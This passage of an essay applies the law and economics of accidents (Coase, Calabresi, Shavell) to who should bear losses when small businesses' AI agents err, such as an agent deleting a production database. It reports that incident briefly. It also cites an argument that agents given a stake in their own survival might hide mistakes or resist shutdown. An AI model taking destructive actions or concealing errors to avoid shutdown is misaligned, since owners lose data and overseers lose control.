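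Outside the Act's scope, the duty to oversee comes mainly from vendors' terms and general negligence law. The research on approval prompts could matter in a dispute over either. If a vendor argues that the owner approved a dangerous command, the owner can point out that 86% of professional testers approved one too, and argue that the vendor should have known how little protection a prompt gives. The vendor could answer that it offered an automated check or a spending limit, which the owner switched off.

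### Why imperfect supervision may be enough

Businesses have always relied on people they cannot watch all day. A shop owner does not read every email an employee sends, and a human bookkeeper can pay the wrong supplier. TV4 lost a finished series to human error. If businesses needed perfect oversight, they could not hire staff, so it would be odd to require it only for agents.

Owners manage this risk with simple limits. A new assistant gets a key to the till but not the safe, and a cheque above a certain amount needs a second signature. The same approach can work for agents because few of their actions are consequential. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents using its models appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would average fewer than two that needed the owner's attention. If each review took half a minute, the owner would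 spend less than a minute a day on those actions, compared with 100 minutes to review all 200.

That estimate is probably too low for many small businesses. Anthropic's model classified the actions, and almost half of them came from software work, where agents spend much of their time reading and editing files. An agent that mostly sends emails and pays bills takes irreversible actions far more often. If a tenth of its actions were irreversible, the owner would have to review 20 a day, which would still be manageable because it would take ten minutes.

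The comparison with staff has limits. An employee who enters a wrong price usually makes the mistake once or twice before a colleague or customer mentions it, whereas an agent can repeat it in every conversation overnight. An owner can learn over several months whether an employee is reliable, but a vendor's update can change how an agent behaves from one day to the next.

Limits also cannot catch every mistake. A $5,000 payment limit does not stop a $4,800 payment to the wrong supplier, and restoring a backup does not undo a promise to a customer. The shop can still protect itself against selling the chairs for $25 by setting a minimum price in its checkout system, where the agent cannot change it. Limiting what an agent tells customers about refunds or delivery dates is much harder.

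The owner also has to choose the limits and set them up correctly. Most of Yan's participants avoided firm rules when they could set them, even though "never" was the setting that worked. Connected services do not always offer a suitable limit either. Railway has promised tokens with more precise permissions, according to the newsletter Savvymonk. When PocketOS, a software company, created its token, its founder did not realize that the token could delete the production database, and a florist would be unlikely to discover this without help.

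## Which party can prevent or absorb the loss most cheaply

An owner can set spending limits and keep backups, which take money or time, and the vendor and the connected services can take precautions too. Economists who study accidents ask which precautions cost less than the losses they prevent, and which liability rules lead people to take them. They measure risk by the expected loss, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. For example, a 1% yearly chance of losing $60,000 is an expected loss of $600 a year.

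### Bargaining and the least-cost avoider

If two sides can bargain freely, the liability rule may not affect how much damage occurs. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, imagined a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's farm, where a third steer destroys an extra $3 of crops. If the rancher is liable, keeping that steer costs $3 in compensation. If the rancher isn't liable, the farmer will offer up to $3 to get rid of the steer, and a rancher who keeps it gives up that money. Under either rule, the rancher keeps the steer only if it brings in more than $3, so the rule affects who ends up richer but not the number of cattle.

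This result assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase called "very unrealistic". A shop would pay its vendor an extra $20 a year for a safeguard worth hundreds, but negotiating for it would cost both of them more than $20. The liability rule therefore does affect which precautions the parties take.

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) suggests putting the cost of accidents on the party that can avoid them most cheaply, often called the least-cost avoider. If nobody knows which party that is, it suggests choosing the one that can most cheaply persuade the other to act. For AI agents, the party that can do this is usually the vendor. It can change its price list to offer all its customers a discount for keeping backups, whereas one customer cannot easily pay a vendor to redesign an agent.

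Calabresi and Melamed treated efficiency as one consideration alongside justice and the distribution of wealth. A country could decide to protect small firms from ruinous losses even if the firms could have prevented those losses more cheaply.

### A $20 precaution

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of making an error that costs the customer $60,000. The vendor can reduce the chance to 0.2% for $20 per customer, perhaps with a check that blocks destructive commands. The customer can get the same reduction by paying a consultant $400 to restrict the agent's access.

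| Who acts | Cost of the precaution | Expected loss | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $600 | $600 |
| Customer | $400 | $120 | $520 |
| Vendor | $20 | $120 | $140 |

The vendor should spend the $20, because doing so reduces the expected loss by $480. The customer should not then hire the consultant for $400, because only $120 of expected loss remains.

But if the vendor's terms cap its liability at $240, the precaution lowers its expected payment only from $2.40 to $0.48. The vendor would spend $20 to save $1.92, so liability alone gives it no reason to act. The precaution would pay for itself only if each accident cost the vendor at least $2,500 in compensation, lost customers or repairs.

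Negligence law does not solve this, because an enforceable cap usually covers ordinary negligence too. Under a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a party is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. A vendor that saves $20 by leaving a $480 risk in place fails this test. *Operational Agency* (2026) also treats brittle safeguards and missing human oversight as evidence that a developer did not take reasonable care. But even a customer who proves carelessness may recover only $240 under the cap.

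A liability cap affects incentives in much the same way as a lack of money. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a party with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because it cannot lose more than it has. Removing the cap would therefore have less effect on a small vendor with few assets.

The vendor also has less incentive to prevent losses when some customers never sue. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, discusses this problem alongside that of defendants who cannot pay. In this example, though, full liability would give the vendor enough reason to take the precaution even if few customers enforced it. If the vendor compensated only one in 20 of the customers it harmed, the precaution would still save it $24 a year per customer.

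The answer also depends on the vendor's size. If the check costs $200,000 a year to run, a vendor with 10,000 customers spends $20 on each. A vendor with 400 customers would spend $500 on each. That is more than the check saves and more than the consultant charges, so in that case the customer is the least-cost avoider.

One accident can have several causes, each with its own least-cost avoider. In the PocketOS case, PocketOS could have moved the token and Railway could have delayed deletions, both at low cost. A rule that puts the whole loss on one company does not account for the inexpensive precautions available to the others.

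### When both sides should act

In the 1970s, the economist John Brown and then Steven Shavell developed models in which both the injurer and the victim can take precautions. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, explains that if either party must always bear the full loss, the other has no financial reason to be careful.

Suppose the customer in the example can also keep an independent backup for $60 a year. The backup reduces the loss in an accident from $60,000 to $10,000, but it does not make an accident less likely. If only the customer acts, the total cost is $160 a year, with $60 for the backup and $100 in expected loss. The cheapest outcome is for both to act, which costs $100 a year, with $20 for the vendor's check, $60 for the backup and $20 in expected loss.

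The next table shows what each side would do under different rules if it knew the risks and took only the precautions that saved it money.

| Rule | Vendor pays for the check? | Customer keeps a backup? | Total per year | Customer's share of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's liability capped at $240 | No | Yes | $160 | $9,760 of $10,000 |
| Vendor pays everything | Yes | No | $140 | Nothing |
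| Each pays half | Yes | No | $140 | $30,000 of $60,000 |
| Customer pays the first $10,000 | Yes | No | $140 | $10,000 of $60,000 |
| Customer pays two-thirds | Yes | Yes | $100 | About $6,700 of $10,000 |
| Vendor's liability capped at $5,000 | Yes | Yes | $100 | $5,000 of $10,000 |
| Vendor pays only what a backup would not have saved | Yes | Yes | $100 | Nothing |

An even split fails here because the customer would have to spend $60 on a backup to save $50. For both sides to act, the customer has to bear between 60% and 75% of the loss. The $10,000 deductible also fails, because the customer pays $10,000 with or without a backup. That encourages the customer to prevent accidents but not to make them smaller.

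The last rule gives both sides the right incentive and leaves a careful customer with no loss. It resembles what Shavell calls strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, under which victims recover only if they took proper care. The rule works well for backups, because a court can easily check whether one existed, but it is harder to judge whether a florist gave an agent sensible permissions.

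A $5,000 cap also leads both sides to take precautions, even though the vendor pays at most a twelfth of a $60,000 loss. A rule can therefore give people enough incentive to prevent accidents without fully compensating those who are harmed.

All of these results assume that each side knows what the other can do. In *Least-Cost Avoidance*, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007) modeled accidents that either party could prevent alone. If neither party in their model knows the other's costs, both take too little care, because each one's precautions also reduce the other's risk of liability. A shop owner who assumes that the vendor blocks dangerous commands, and a vendor that assumes its customers keep backups, could make the same mistake. But the parties in the model cannot communicate, while a vendor can at least tell its customers which precautions it does not take.

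### Whether competition can discipline vendors

If buyers could judge safety, vendors might take precautions even without liability. Shavell argues that an informed customer compares full prices, which are the sale price plus the losses the customer expects to bear. An agent without the check costs $480 a year plus a $600 expected loss, for a full price of $1,080. A competing agent with the check costs $500 plus a $120 expected loss, for a full price of $620, so the customer should choose it.

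But if customers cannot tell which of the two agents is safer, the safer one just looks $20 more expensive. Shavell expects commercial buyers to understand risks better than consumers do because they buy repeatedly and in large quantities, but a café with one subscription does neither.

Few buyers study the terms. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked visitors to 90 software companies' websites and found that only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement. Most of those read only a small part of it. A firm about to connect an agent to its bank account may read more carefully, but it would still learn only who pays for an accident, not how often the agent causes one.

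Customers who underestimate a risk may also choose the wrong contract. Shavell gives the example of electric pencil sharpeners that sometimes throw off splinters. If buyers think this never happens, they will not pay extra for a warranty that covers it, so manufacturers will disclaim liability and have too little reason to fix the problem. A low liability cap can persist in the market for the same reason.

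This does not mean courts should override every liability cap. A shop with good backups may sensibly prefer a cheap agent with a low cap. As Shavell points out, courts can improve on the contract only if they can tell buyers who accepted a risk from those who misunderstood it.

Concern for its reputation can still push a vendor to prevent accidents. The vendor in the example would have reason to add the check if each accident cost it $2,500, less than six customers pay in a year. Railway added its 48-hour delay within days of the PocketOS deletion, although there was no public sign of a lawsuit. But that accident made international news, and a vendor has less to fear from one that the customer never mentions publicly or that goes to private arbitration.

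### Careless customers and higher prices

Making vendors pay for every loss could encourage customers to use agents carelessly. Customers might skip backups or connect agents to more accounts than the convenience justifies. Shavell distinguishes between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. Courts can often judge the care but seldom the amount. A court could find that a shop stored its password badly, but it would struggle to decide whether connecting a fourth bank account was worth the risk.

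Shavell uses two products to show when strict liability works best. It suits a hypothetical radiation risk from microwave ovens because buyers do not understand the danger and can do little about it, and courts would find the design hard to judge. It suits commercial freezers less well because businesses know that freezers break down, and the loss depends on how they maintain them and how much food they store inside. Few owners can judge an AI agent's design, as with the microwave, but the size of the loss depends on what they connect to the agent, as with the freezer.

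People can exaggerate how careless owners would become if vendors covered their losses. Compensation rarely covers everything an owner loses, which may include a weekend spent rebuilding records or the trust of regular customers. So most owners would try to avoid an accident even if the vendor had promised to pay for it.

Full liability would also raise prices. In the example, if customers kept no backups, the vendor would have to recover $20 for the check and $120 for expected claims, so the yearly price would rise from $480 to $620, before legal costs. A customer that would otherwise face a $600 expected loss would be better off paying the extra $140. Customers who value the agent at only $550 would stop buying it. Under Shavell's analysis, that is an improvement, because the agent's full cost, including accidents, is more than it is worth to them.

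That reasoning fails if a vendor charges everyone the same price, because a single price drives away low-risk customers, as flat-rate insurance does. A shop whose agent adds only $5 to the expected claims would still pay the extra $140. Vendors could avoid this by charging more for agents that can move money or delete records, or by removing those abilities from their cheapest plans.

### Five ways to allocate the loss

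Recent work on AI agents broadly agrees that liability should follow control, but disagrees about the details. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's theory to the whole chain of suppliers and warns that any party not exposed to losses will invest too little in preventing them. Its claim that no country has yet deliberately allocated this liability is too strong, given the EU's new product liability directive, but is fair for most losses small businesses suffer.

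The table applies five approaches to the $60,000 loss, assuming that the customer has no backup.

| Approach | Vendor pays | Customer pays | Vendor's yearly saving from the $20 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor liable for irreversible acts without approval | $60,000 without approval; $240 with it | Nothing; $59,760 | $480; $1.92 |
| Legal minimum of $5,000 for caps | $5,000 | $55,000 | $40 |
| Customer's share limited to $50, as with payment cards | $59,950 | $50 | About $480 |
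| Vendor must insure customers' losses in full | Premiums; the insurer pays the $60,000 | Nothing | Up to $480, if the insurer lowers the premium |
| Contract alone, with a $240 cap | $240 | $59,760 | $1.92 |

**Irreversible acts without approval.** *Delegation Rights* (2026) comes close to this approach. It would hold the provider responsible when an agent exceeds its authority or when automation the provider controls is unsafe, and the account holder responsible for knowingly overriding required warnings and confirmations. The paper presents this as a useful principle, not as a result of its economic model.

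Vendors might respond by adding approval prompts instead of making their agents safer. If a vendor adds a prompt and owners approve the harmful command about 86% of the time, the rate at which Anthropic's professional testers approved dangerous commands, the expected loss falls only from $600 to about $518, and almost all of it moves to the customer. Courts could prevent this by deciding that an owner who approves an unclear prompt has not "knowingly" accepted the risk.

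DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, offers a better test of such a rule. Because liability reaches an agent only through the organizations around it, the rule must lead them to add controls before the agent acts, and those controls should be stricter for actions that are harder to undo. A two-day delay on deletions meets this test better than a prompt.

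The law could set a minimum for liability caps. Durbin and Hawley's AI LEAD Act would partly do this, as German law on standard terms already does. In the example, a $5,000 minimum is enough to make the check worthwhile and would add only about $30 a year to the vendor's costs, including the check.

However, lawmakers would have to choose the figure without knowing what precautions cost. If the check cost $100 per customer, the minimum would have to be $12,500 to have the same effect. The approach also does little for a business that has lost $60,000, since it would still bear $55,000 of the loss.

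**Loss-sharing modelled on payment cards.** US cardholders' liability for fraud is capped at $50, so the card industry bears most of the cost and has a strong reason to detect fraud. In a 1987 article on consumer payments, Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin argued that the law should consider who can spread a loss as well as who can prevent it. A vendor with 10,000 customers can spread a $60,000 loss across them at $6 each, while a shop has to absorb it alone.

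Losses from card fraud are easier to share because each disputed payment has a known amount and the bank can block the card. The cost of a deleted database depends on what the customer stored there and on lost sales, which the customer can only estimate. If customers bore only $50 of the loss, they would also have almost no financial reason to keep backups. The approach fits mistaken payments better than lost data, though disputes over authorization would remain.

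**Compulsory insurance.** *The Agent Economy* (2026) recommends first holding the person or company behind an agent liable, then gradually moving towards required insurance and collateral that the agent itself posts in cryptocurrency. Insurance would help with vendors that have few assets, but they have little reason to buy it voluntarily. Shavell's 1986 paper explains that if a party with $30,000 in assets insures a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium pays for losses it would not otherwise have to bear.

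*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that insurance requirements tend to improve care when insurers can observe it, but weaken the incentive to take care when they cannot. These requirements can also shut out firms with few assets, including start-ups that make safe agents. Requiring collateral could be even more restrictive. If every agent needed $60,000 in reserve and borrowing that money cost 5% a year, the collateral would cost $3,000 a year to cover a $600 expected loss.

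Supporters of leaving these losses to contract can cite *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010), which, as Hylton (2013) notes, found the case for product liability weak for a wide range of products. The *East River* ruling on supertankers reflects a similar preference for contracts. Goldberg and Zipursky replied to the article in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*.

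An agent can be worth buying even under a bad contract. Xu and colleagues suggest that automation is worthwhile if its benefit exceeds the cost of insurance, controls and the remaining risk. With a $240 cap, an uninsured shop that keeps a backup has an expected cost of about $640 a year: $480 for the subscription, $60 for the backup and $100 in expected losses. If the agent saves two hours of work a month at $30 an hour, it is worth $720 a year. But the shop can make this calculation only if it knows the 1% figure, and a single accident could still cost more than it can afford.

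### Profits, fines and liability for the agent itself

Other proposals do not depend on compensating each customer. Shapira and colleagues describe work by legal scholars who would use the doctrine of unjust enrichment to take away profits a company earned unfairly at others' expense. A vendor with 10,000 customers saves $200,000 a year by omitting the check. If a court could take that money, the vendor would have less reason to omit the check, although the right amount would be hard to calculate for a real product.

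*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law will need the option of holding AI agents themselves accountable, as well as the people behind them. It compares holding only the people accountable to a legal system that could punish Walmart for an employee's violent crime but could not punish the employee. The paper assumes that agents will pursue their own goals in ways their principals cannot predict.

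DeBardeleben replies that today's systems have no career or reputation to protect, and that giving them a strong interest in their own survival might lead them to hide mistakes or resist being shut down. A fine on an agent would also compensate nobody unless somebody had given the agent money. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that designers and operators might point to an agent's autonomy to escape responsibility. It quotes the legal scholars Ayres and Balkin, who argue that people should not get "a reduced duty of care" by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

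Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa favour regulation for accidents that either side could prevent. A regulator can fine a company for omitting a precaution before anyone suffers a loss, so the company cannot leave prevention to the other side. Their comparison assumes an ideal regulator that companies do not influence. In practice, regulators could fairly easily require a delay before an agent's deletions become permanent, but a rule that stops an agent from promising the wrong refund would be much harder to write.
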